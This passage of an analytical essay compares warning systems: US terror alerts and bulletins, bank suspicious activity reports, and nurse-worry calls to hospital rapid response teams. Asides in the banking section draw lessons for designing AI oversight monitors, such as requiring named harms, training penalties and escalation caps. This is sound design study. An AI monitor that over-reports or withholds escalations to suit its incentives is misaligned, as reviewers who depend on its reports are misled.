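| 1 Aug 2004 | 10 Nov 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Al-Qaeda had been planning attacks on financial institutions |
| 7 July 2005 | 12 Aug 2005 | Mass transit | Bombings in London that day |
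| 10 Aug 2006 | 13 Aug 2006 (red to orange) | Red for flights from the UK, orange for other flights | A plot to bomb flights from the UK |

The first five increases gave people little to act on. Even the warning about flats and hotels named no city or region. Police chiefs complained that they heard about changes from television, and the chief in Portland, Maine, said official notice had arrived eight hours after CNN's report. In 2004 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked 84 agencies, states and territories about the system. Lichtblau's *GAO Report Questions Value of Color-Coded Terror Warnings* reported that GAO had concluded the scale was too vague and confusing to help many police forces prepare. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) says the department had not yet officially documented its procedures for communicating a change of level.

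Vague warnings were also expensive. According to a survey of 145 cities, their extra security cost a total of $70 million for each week of heightened alert. If that weekly figure held throughout, the five nationwide increases cost those cities about $900 million.

Nobody can say how much of this money went on false alarms. When the department lowered the level, it often said that a holiday had passed or that the authorities had disrupted plots. If extra security had deterred an attack, outsiders would have seen the same thing as if nobody had planned one.

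A task force reviewed the system in 2009. According to extracts published by Security Debrief, it found that the scale worked fairly well for institutions but poorly for the public, who had little confidence in it. A likely reason is that families had only the colour, without the list of steps that federal agencies had for orange. The task force also found that the system had no dedicated staff for a crisis, and it asked the department to set criteria for issuing an alert.

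### The tests of 2011

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in 2011. It had no standing level, so the public heard nothing unless there was an alert. The Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* defines the two types of alert:

- An elevated alert warned of a credible terrorist threat that was "general in both timing and potential location", provided it was reasonable to recommend protective measures.
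- An imminent alert warned of a "credible, specific, and impending terrorist threat or on-going attack".

Only the second test required much detail. A credible report that a group was planning to bomb trains in the US could have met the first test, even without a city or date.

Each alert had to state its type and when the department had issued it, summarise the threat, and tell people what the government was doing and what they could do themselves. It could also name a region, a form of transport or a type of infrastructure if the department had that information. Most of the five parts of a full prediction were therefore optional, but every alert had to include advice on how to respond, which the colours had never offered the public much of.

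Every alert also had an end date, so it could lapse without anyone having to declare the country safe. The Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011) calls the end date a "sunset provision", and officials had to make a new decision to extend an alert. Under the colour scale, a warning lasted until someone lowered the level, and an official who did that could expect blame if an attack followed. Jeh Johnson, who became Secretary of Homeland Security in 2013, said in VOA's *US Updates Terror Alert System* (2015), "Once you elevate, it's difficult to de-escalate." The orange level for flights was still in force in January 2008, 17 months after the plot that prompted it.

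### Why there were no alerts

By December 2015 the department had issued no alerts of either type. It said no threat had reached the required level. If so, the test worked, and the country avoided a series of costly warnings that contained little information.

Some evidence supports the department. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that intelligence before recent attacks, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, had never been specific enough to change the alert status. If officials had no sign of a plot, a looser test would not have produced a warning about it. The newspaper's other example, the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood in Texas, happened under the colour scale, and officials gave no warning even though they were free to issue vague ones.

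But a lack of qualifying threats probably explains only part of the absence of alerts. The response to the Boston bombing suggests that officials were reluctant to use the system even when a threat seemed to qualify. The two attackers were at large for four days, during which they killed a police officer and threw explosives at others. That looks like an "on-going attack", yet the department issued no imminent alert. An alert might have added little, though, because people learned of the danger from the police and the news.

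Johnson also said the department had considered an alert earlier in 2015 but decided it lacked enough specific information. He did not describe the threat, so outsiders cannot judge whether the department failed to warn of a real one. The decision suggests that officials wanted more detail than an elevated alert required. The department's fact sheet defines an elevated alert as a warning about a threat that is general in time and place, but it also says that either type of alert needs a "credible, specific" threat. The two statements are compatible if "specific" refers to the attacker or the method, but a cautious official could easily read them as ruling out alerts about vague threats.

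The type of terrorism had also changed. Johnson worried about people who radicalised themselves online and might attack with little or no notice. Such a person may never discuss the plan with anyone, so agencies have no plot to discover. The combined danger from such people can be real and growing even though no single case meets the test for a specific threat. Johnson told reporters that the government had relied on a model that "does not accurately take account of the current environment", according to The Washington Times (2015).

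So the tests, or the way officials applied them, probably prevented a public alert about a general danger. This mattered only if a general warning would have helped people, and there is little evidence in the later record that it would have.

### A lower channel for general warnings

On 16 December 2015, two weeks after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the department added a third type of notice, the bulletin. A bulletin describes general trends in terrorism and suggests what the public can do, in situations that don't justify an alert. The department had already issued general warnings about al-Qaeda in September and November 2003 without changing the colour.

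The first bulletin warned of self-radicalised attackers and was due to last six months. It was still in force on 12 June 2016, when a gunman who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida. The bulletin was right about the kind of attacker but gave no indication of where to look. It may have led people to report other suspects, but there is no public count of such reports. HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack* reported that the department issued its second bulletin after the attack.

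Bulletins then became nearly permanent. Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen extended one in May 2018, and her department said the country still faced threats from extremists at home and abroad. By late 2022 the department had issued seven since January 2021. The seventh replaced one that was about to expire and again described a "heightened threat environment", according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence*. When a threat is "heightened" for nearly two years, readers can't tell what normal level it is being compared with, a problem Johndroe had described before the colour-coded system existed. An end date does little if officials keep renewing the warning in almost the same words.

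The bulletins therefore brought back some of the old vagueness, but with a much smaller burden. They explain the concern in writing and do not oblige federal agencies to tighten security, whereas a change of colour did. By the cost test, a warning that requires little of its readers can rest on weaker evidence. However, the public can easily miss the difference between a bulletin and an alert. The Security Magazine headline called the bulletin an "alert", although the department had created bulletins for cases that did not justify one.

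A general warning can also include something readers can check. On 22 June 2025, after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the department issued a bulletin while saying that it knew of no specific credible threats. In the bulletin, it predicted low-level cyber attacks and said that extremist violence in the United States would become more likely if Iran's leaders issued a religious ruling calling for retaliation. Such a ruling is what intelligence analysts call an indicator, and anyone following the news could watch for it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, still complained that the department had issued the warning "without any context" in a statement published by the committee's Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland* (2025).

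That bulletin expired in September 2025. The department does not appear to have issued any elevated or imminent alerts since 2015, so in practice the system has consisted only of lower-level bulletins.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The department published no new bulletin in the following weeks, even after violence at home that included an attack on a Michigan synagogue. Tom Warrick, a former counterterrorism official at the department, called the silence "baffling" in The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026).

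The wording of the test cannot explain this silence, because a bulletin needs no specific threat and the department had issued one in similar circumstances nine months earlier. The department's website was not being updated during a lapse in funding, but Javed Ali, another former official, doubted that this was the reason (Salon, *DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks*, 2026). Talcott (2026), in *‘A lack of consistency’*, found that some officials wanted to share what they knew while others feared causing panic. The department appears to have issued no public bulletin by 18 November, when the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that Iranian threats to Americans at home and abroad had "substantially increased" (Reuters, *Threats from Iran have increased substantially, US intelligence director says*, 2026).

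Meanwhile, agencies were warning the police privately. A bulletin for law enforcement at the start of March called a large attack unlikely but said Iran and its allies probably posed a persistent threat of targeted attacks, according to ABC News' *Department of Homeland Security warns of potential attacks amid Iran operation* (2026). The FBI had also told police in California that Iran had allegedly hoped to launch drones at the state from a ship if the United States attacked. The FBI named the attacker, method and trigger, but not the ship or the targets. The White House press secretary said no such threat had ever existed.

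Private warnings can meet resistance too. *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026) reports that in early March the White House held back a bulletin for state and local police. An official told the reporters that the draft offered too little insight and was badly written. Another official told Talcott that the draft had noted no specific threat to the public, while a White House spokeswoman denied that anyone had blocked it. It is unclear whether a lack of specifics caused the delay.

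The Department of Homeland Security was already sending private bulletins to the police before 2015, according to Security Magazine's *Homeland Security to Begin Issuing New Threat Advisories* (2015). A threat that never became a public alert could therefore still reach people able to investigate it, which limits what the public record can show about a named-harm rule.

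## Bank reports of suspicious activity

Officials went years without issuing a public terror alert, partly because they wanted specific threats. American banks work under a much looser test and have filed millions of warnings. A bank must send the government a suspicious activity report when it sees a customer's money move in a way it can't explain. It has to describe what happened in detail, but it doesn't have to know which crime the customer committed, if any, or predict what harm will follow.

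### The legal test

The test appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank must report a transaction, or several related ones, if they total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does.
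- The customer has arranged the transaction to evade the laws on bank reporting.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

The words "has reason to suspect" mean that a bank can break the rule without suspecting anything, if the facts should have made it suspicious. A bank may also report transactions that do not meet the test.

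The last item on the list differs most from a named-harm rule because the bank doesn't need a theory of the crime. But before filing a report, the bank must look for an innocent explanation and fail to find one. A developer could require the same of an AI monitor, which would have to list the ordinary explanations it had considered and explain why they didn't fit. A reviewer could check that reasoning, and the monitor would not have to predict what would happen.

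The report is a form with a written narrative. The form lists categories of activity, some as loose as a transaction that doesn't fit the customer's usual pattern. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports, has long told banks that a good narrative covers who, what, when, where and how, and explains why the bank finds the activity suspicious.

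### From an alert to a report

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400, $9,700 and $9,200 in cash within eight days. Banks must report all cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid this is itself a crime, called structuring. The bank's monitoring software looks for repeated deposits just under $10,000, so it raises an alert.

An analyst at the bank opens the alert and checks the account's history. If the café has banked similar sums every summer, the analyst closes the alert. If the café normally takes $4,000 a week and the owner sent most of the new money abroad the next day, the analyst passes the case to an investigator. The investigator writes the narrative, and a compliance officer decides whether to file the report. The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If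 the laundering is still going on, the bank must also call the police. It must not tell the café owner about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for making one.

The report then goes into FinCEN's database, which 464 agencies can search directly. An agent may read it within weeks, or it may sit unread until someone searches for the owner's name. So a report does not always take up an investigator's time, unlike a flag in a reviewer's queue.

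### How much investigators use

No official statistics cover the first step, from alert to report. The most useful figures come from a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, about their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The other 96% of alerts give only a rough estimate of the share of false alarms, because an analyst's decision not to file doesn't prove the customer was innocent. Among banks that kept track, the police or another agency followed up on a median of 4% of reports. That understates how much agencies use the reports, because they can search the database without telling the bank.

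Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. Banks and credit unions filed a little over half of those, and casinos, money-transfer firms and others filed the rest.

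Nobody knows what share of these reports investigators use. *GAO: Make FinCEN Data Available to Financial Institutions* (Baumann, 2022) reported that FinCEN has said it cannot provide full data because it is not sure what other agencies do with the reports. The best evidence comes from the IRS's criminal investigators. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of their new investigations began with a filing under the bank reporting laws, and about nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports, according to *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. But 88.6% of the new investigations had at least one filing about the main subject. The filings are much more often a source of evidence about someone already under suspicion than the first sign of a crime.

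Critics of the system concentrate on the first of those figures. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the tax investigators opened about 2,600 cases. On that estimate, suspicious activity reports started about 275 of them, or about one for every 17,000 reports filed that year. (Anthony gives 275 as the number for all types of filing, but that number would be nearer 308.) The comparison is harsh because it covers only one agency and leaves out reports that helped with cases already open. The FBI reported links to bank filings in 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. FinCEN does not say how many of these investigations a filing started.

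### The crying-wolf model

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) offers an explanation for the volume of reports. The government fines banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be laundering, but not for reporting honest customers. An unsure bank will therefore report whenever the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of filing a report.

In this invented example, a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 20 are laundering. Its software is right 90% of the time, so it marks 18 of the 20 as suspicious, and also 98 of the 980 honest ones. Each report costs the bank $100. If the bank doesn't report a laundering transaction, the authorities have a 5% chance of discovering it anyway and fining the bank. The authorities have enough staff to investigate 100 reports, which they choose at random.

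| | Fine of $100,000 | Fine of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for not reporting a marked transaction | $776 | $7,759 |
| Expected fine for not reporting an unmarked one | $11 | $113 |
| Reports the bank files | 116 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 15.5% | 2% |
| Laundering found in 100 investigations | about 16 | 2 |

The bank reports only the transactions its software flags when the fine is lower, but when the fine is higher, it saves money by reporting every transaction. Reports then don't help the authorities tell which transactions are suspicious.

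Abolishing the fine would not help, because the bank would then have no reason to pay for monitoring. In the model, prosecutions rise with the fine up to a point and then fall back to where they began. Besides lower fines, Takáts proposes charging the bank for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150, which is more than the $113 the bank expects to lose by not reporting an unmarked transaction. The bank would therefore go back to filing 116 reports even at the higher fine. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group and keep the incentive.

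The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder and catch more unreported cases, so the same fine puts more pressure on banks to report.

The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports contain amounts, names and a narrative, so investigators can put the worst ones first. The more reliably they can do this, the less damage weak reports do. The model would fit well if an AI monitor wrote an equally alarming paragraph about every session, because reviewers would then receive a large number of reports that all look alike.

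### Evidence for and against over-reporting

The American record up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 2001 attacks and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned of "defensive filing", in which banks report transactions to protect themselves, whether or not they find them suspicious. The extra reports didn't necessarily cause the decline in prosecutions, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001.

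Italian data provide a better test because they show how banks behaved before and after an inspection. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Some banks had apparently been missing cases worth reporting, and pressure from the authorities made them look harder.

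dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy's move in 2009 from fixed criteria to the banks' own judgement of risk. The new approach was supposed to reduce false alarms. They conclude that false alarms probably increased while misses fell. They inferred the fall in misses from a theoretical model, since nobody can count laundering that went unnoticed. If they are right, over-reporting brought some benefit as well as noise, which Takáts's extreme case leaves out.

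### Joining weak reports into a case

A bank sees only its own accounts, and a launderer may use a dozen banks. A report that looks useless on its own can become valuable when an investigator finds a second one about the same person or company. In IRS (2026), Guy Ficco, the head of the agency's criminal investigators, called the reports "essential puzzle pieces".

The best-known example is the case of Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York. Newspapers reported in 2008 that one bank had told the authorities that Spitzer seemed to be breaking up payments to avoid attention, and another had reported odd shell companies. Tax investigators at first suspected corruption or blackmail, but found that his money was going to the shell companies, which were a front for a prostitution ring. Spitzer resigned, and prosecutors brought no charges against him. If the first bank had needed to name the offence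 before filing, it would probably have named the wrong one or not filed at all.

FinCEN also combines reports on a much larger scale. It examined 67,540 filings from 2023 to 2025 and identified nearly $5 billion that might be connected to human smuggling, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*. Different firms had noticed different signs, including payments between people with no verifiable relationship, accounts with too much cash, and travel agencies that might have been moving migrants. Banks filed only about 3% of the reports, but these covered about 61% of the money. A similar analysis linked 33,904 filings to about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Both totals cover suspected activity and don't measure how many people went to prison.

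Large cases can draw on hundreds of reports. The 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's latest awards involved 16,172 filings, an average of about 440 each. These are the system's best results, though, and there is no matching count of reports that never helped anyone.

Pooling reports depends on facts that an investigator can match, such as a name, an account number or a date. A note that a customer seemed untrustworthy would be no use. This supports requiring a monitor to give details when it escalates, though the useful details are about what happened rather than about predicted harm. Pooling is also a reason to store weak flags even when nobody has time to read them, especially when the evidence is spread over many transcripts. However, storing reports keeps millions of people who did nothing wrong in a database that the police can search without a warrant.

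### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to four questions about what the rules require. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible, said in the announcement, FinCEN (2025), that reports should help law enforcement and not end up "overwhelming the system with noise". America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* sets out the answers:

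- Cash transactions near $10,000 do not require a report unless the bank has some reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules.
- A bank does not have to carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a report.
- A bank does not have to follow FinCEN's suggested timetable for repeat reports, which asked for one about every 90 days while the activity continued.
- A bank does not have to write down why it decided not to file.

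The first answer deals with cases like the café. Three deposits near $10,000 are a reason to look at the account, but the bank must report them only if there is something more, such as the transfers abroad. The last answer changes the incentives in Takáts's model. If an analyst has to write a memo to justify closing a case, filing a report takes hardly any more work and is safer. Without the memo, closing a case takes less work than reporting it, which discourages filing much as a small reporting fee would.

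In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform that would let banks focus more on higher-risk customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in July, under which supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. That would reduce banks' fear of being punished for a single missed report. Both were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster.

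Regulators also confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as it does not reveal the existence of a report. A good answer could prevent a false alarm, but the question might alert a criminal.

It is too early to know whether these changes have reduced the number of reports. The 4.8 million filings were made in the year that ended nine days before the first change.

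### The low standard and the penalties

Banks now file several times as many reports as they did 20 years ago. The low legal standard permits this many reports but doesn't explain the growth, because its wording has hardly changed since 1996. Fines are one likely cause. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank. Online fraud and better monitoring software probably contributed too, and no study has separated their effects. The Italian inspections are the clearest sign that enforcement matters, because reporting rose while the legal standard stayed the same.

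Most of the alerts that analysts close would be false even at a bank that faced no fines, because money laundering is rare. Raising the standard for filing would do little to reduce their number, because the software raises an alert before anyone knows whether the transaction meets the standard.

A precise standard can also produce too many reports. The rule for reporting large cash transactions leaves almost nothing to judgement, and financial firms filed 21.5 million of these automatic reports in fiscal 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports. GAO has suggested adjusting the $10,000 threshold to reduce the number of reports that nobody uses.

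An AI monitor pays no fines, but the second half of the problem can still affect it, because its developer decides how heavily to penalise misses and false alarms in training. A developer that fears lawsuits over missed dangers may penalise misses much more heavily than false alarms. The monitor's reports also cost almost nothing to produce. In the example above, if a report cost one cent instead of $100, any fine above about $88 would make the bank report everything. FinCEN has estimated that a person needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a report, and that effort discourages a few weak ones. A language model can write a detailed narrative, or name a harm, in seconds. A developer who wanted the effect of Takáts's fee would have to create it another way, such as by limiting how many cases the monitor may escalate each day.

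## Calling for help because a nurse is worried

A bank that reports a customer has to describe the transactions that made it suspicious, but at many hospitals a nurse who is worried about a patient can call an emergency team without naming an illness or pointing to an abnormal measurement. Researchers have followed what happens to these patients, so medicine has some of the best evidence on warnings given without an explanation.

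### Two ways to summon the team

Patients on ordinary wards often have abnormal vital signs, such as a racing pulse or low blood pressure, for hours before their hearts stop. Hospitals began setting up rapid response teams in the 1990s to intervene during those hours. The team comes to the bedside, examines the patient and decides whether to start treatment or move them to intensive care.

One way to summon the team is to use a measured threshold, and *Clinical Sign-Based Rapid Response Team Call Criteria* describes two kinds. A hospital can set a limit for a single measurement, such as an oxygen level below 90%, or add up points for several measurements in an early warning score. In the Modified Early Warning Score, a pulse between 111 and 129 adds two points, and blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness can add more. A total of 4 is a common trigger.

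The other reason to call for help is concern, usually a nurse's. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, define nurse worry as clinical reasoning combined with intuition that occurs before the patient gets worse. Suppose a man has a pulse of 115 two days after an operation, and his other measurements are normal. He scores 2, which is too low for a call. But the nurse who looked after him yesterday thinks he is paler and slower to answer, so the nurse can call under the worry criterion.

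A worried nurse who calls for help implicitly predicts that a particular patient may become dangerously ill within hours or days, but does not name the cause. A rule requiring a named harm would allow the call if "this patient is deteriorating" were specific enough, but would block it if the nurse had to give a diagnosis.

Requiring a diagnosis would probably mean that some deteriorating patients are missed. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* points out that someone having a heart attack can score below 5 on the National Early Warning Score, a British scale. Nurses also hold back from calling for help, and *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that they struggle to put into words, or justify, a concern based on subtle signs when the vital signs have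 not changed.

The teams are widely used, but their benefit is uncertain. Many observational studies found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths in hospitals that had them. But Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled three randomised trials of such systems and found no clear effect on cardiac arrests. The odds of an arrest were 6% lower, with a margin of error from 23% lower to 14% higher.

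### How often nurses use it, and how well it predicts

Estimates of how often worry prompts a call vary widely, partly because hospitals count differently. *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* covers 3,841 patients who moved to intensive care, or to the step-down unit one level below it, after a team call. Staff could give several reasons for a call. They cited worry in 64% of calls, about twice as often as low oxygen, and it was the only reason in 22% of cases. *Vital Signs Predict Rapid-Response Team Activation Within Twelve Hours* (2016) gives a single reason for each of 474 calls soon after admission, and staff concern accounts for 2.7%. If a nurse is worried and the patient's blood pressure has also collapsed, staff who can record only one reason will probably choose the blood pressure.

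Worry was a poor guide to which of the 3,841 patients would die. Staff had cited it for 65% of those who survived and 61% of those who died, a difference that could be due to chance. Low oxygen, which is measured, was a better guide. Staff had cited it for 28% of survivors and 44% of those who died. However, everyone in the study was ill enough to need closer care, so its data can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate for worry.

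To test whether a nurse's worry predicts deterioration, researchers have to record worry about every patient, including those who recover. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) did this in four units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses scored their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift and again if it changed. The study covered 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts, with 169 serious events, and concluded that worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours.

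Even so, events occurred only about once in every 184 patient-shifts, so most worries would be false alarms even if nurses were very good judges. If they worried about 80% of the patients who were about to get worse and 5% of the rest (both figures are invented), only about one worry in 12 would be right.

The systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015) also found that nurses frequently described worrying before a patient's vital signs had changed. But all the studies in the review looked back at past cases, and nurses who know that a patient collapsed may remember more unease than they felt at the time. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (2026), a study of 4,581 patients seen by a response team, suggests that other bedside observations may show the need for help better than changes in vital signs do.

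### Turning worry into a checklist

The 2015 review sorted the causes of nurses' worry into 37 signs and symptoms under ten headings. Douw and colleagues, a Dutch team, turned worry into a scored checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS). It has nine indicators:

- breathing
- circulation
- rigors, which are bouts of violent shivering
- mental state
- agitation
- pain
- an unexpected course of illness
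- the patient's own feeling of being unwell
- the nurse's subjective observations

A second nurse could check most of the items on the checklist at the bedside, although the last is close to a hunch. The checklist lets a nurse explain a worry without making a diagnosis, much as a bank can describe an unusual transfer without knowing what crime is involved. A hospital can also score the checklist and compare the score with what happened to the patient.

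*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* tested a nurse-worry checklist on surgical wards where patients wore wireless sensors. The researchers found that the checklist could help identify patients who had complications. Nurses often worried because a patient had reported feeling worse, which no sensor measures.

### Software that looks for nurses' concern

Nurses also show worry without calling anyone, by checking a patient more often, taking a blood pressure in the middle of the night or adding a comment to the record. Colleagues rarely read those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a figure in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no good equivalent.

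Sarah Rossetti, a nursing and informatics researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues built software called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses). It estimates each patient's risk every hour from how nurses keep the record, including how often and when they enter observations. It displays the result as green, yellow or red, without identifying an illness or what the nurse noticed.

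Wan and colleagues studied the records of intensive-care patients in 208 American hospitals, using the 24 hours that ended 12 hours before each patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went home. Patients who died or had a cardiac arrest had an average of 37.5 heart-rate entries in that time, compared with 24.7 for those who went home.

Rossetti's team tested CONCERN in a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems either to have staff see the scores or to carry on as usual. The trial ran for a year in four hospitals and covered 60,893 stays. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients.

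Liu, a reviewer for the medical site JournalFeed, gives the adjusted results with their margins of error. The table uses these figures except for the length of stay, which Rossetti's team corrected in 2026, and the central figure for sepsis, which comes from the Columbia team.

| Outcome | Effect of showing staff the score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in hospital | 36% lower | 22% to 47% lower |
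| Length of stay | 4% shorter | 1% to 7% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 7.5% lower | 1% to 14% lower |
| Unplanned moves to intensive care | 25% more likely | 9% to 43% more likely |

Before the correction, the reported reduction in length of stay was 11.2%. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced in April 2025 that CONCERN had cut the average stay by more than half a day. Yin and colleagues' corrected figure implies a much smaller reduction.

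Unplanned moves to intensive care increased while deaths fell, so at least some of the extra moves were probably cases of patients getting help sooner rather than false alarms. The score still increases demand for scarce intensive-care beds, and Liu recommends that hospitals add beds before adopting the system.

Columbia also said in its announcement that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, does not include earlier detection among the outcomes the trial aimed to improve, which were deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned moves to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days.

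### What the CONCERN trial leaves open

The trial is strong evidence that the whole system helped, but it does not show that nurses' intuition was the reason. Staff in the CONCERN units also had a new display and training in how to use it. Extra entries in a record do not always start with a nurse's hunch, either. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that a relative may have fetched the nurse, or a doctor may have asked for more information. An abnormal measurement could also prompt more checks.

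Another weakness is that nurses record observations differently. Gleason notes that recording habits vary between hospitals, units and even nurses on one unit, and that a nurse on a hectic shift may enter observations late. The software could then underestimate the risk when the ward is busiest. The trial also left out some kinds of patient. At one of the two health systems, children's, emergency, cancer and psychiatric units did not use CONCERN, according to *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

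Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists several follow-up studies by the same team. One found that among 54 patients who developed sepsis, those who moved to intensive care sooner after their score rose were less likely to die. The group was small and was chosen after the trial. Another study found a larger fall in the risk of death among patients whose first language was not English. Perhaps a score that needs no conversation helps most when a patient has trouble describing symptoms, but the study did not test why.

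Wan and colleagues tested how much record-keeping patterns add to vital signs. Their models had to predict, 12 hours ahead, which intensive-care patients would die or have a cardiac arrest:

| Information used | Share of alerts that were right | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and consciousness | 12% | 24% |
| Nurses' record-keeping | 19% | 23% |
| Both | 26% | 28% |

A model using record-keeping alone produced fewer false alarms than the vital-sign score and caught about as many patients. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, but roughly three in four of the combined model's alerts were wrong, and it missed more than two-thirds of the patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest. These models were simpler than CONCERN, which also uses the time of day.

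### Martha's Rule

In England, Martha's Rule now lets patients and relatives, as well as staff, call for an urgent review by a different clinical team without having to say what they think is wrong. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died in 2021 after hospital staff failed to act on her parents' concerns.

Hospitals received 13,481 of these calls between September 2024 and March 2026, 72% of them through the process for families and carers, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026*. About a third of the calls, 4,336, concerned acute deterioration. Of those, 574 led to a move to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care, and 1,930 led to other changes in treatment. Together, that is nearly one in five of all calls. There is no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened without the calls.

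The share of calls about acute deterioration fell from 41% of the first 5,583 calls to about 26% of the calls since then. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* gives the first figure, and the second comes from subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones. The scheme grew from about 147 hospital sites to more than 200 over the same period, so the newer sites may differ from the first ones. Or people may have begun to call about less urgent problems as more of them heard of the rule.

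NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 61% of the 1,781 staff calls up to February helped identify acute deterioration, about twice the rate for all callers. Staff experience is one likely reason. Staff also have other ways to get help, so they may use the helpline mainly for serious cases.

Families' calls can still be justified despite their lower success rate. A relative may notice a change that a nurse who has just come on shift cannot see, and an unnecessary review does little harm compared with a death. The health service appears to think the calls are worth answering, since it plans to extend the rule to every accident and emergency department in England by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

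### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff who hear one false alarm after another start to respond slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* (Cato, McGrow and Rossetti, 2020) describes it in nurses who use software that warns of sepsis. Many of the alerts are about patients who clearly aren't at risk, and nurses eventually tire of the interruptions.

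Sepsis alerts name a specific illness and still cause alarm fatigue, so naming the harm is not enough to prevent that fatigue. CONCERN names no illness, but its design avoids some of it. Gleason says the system sits inside the patient's record, where staff can click for details, and does not force them to stop and acknowledge an alert. However, staff can overlook a display more easily than an alarm.

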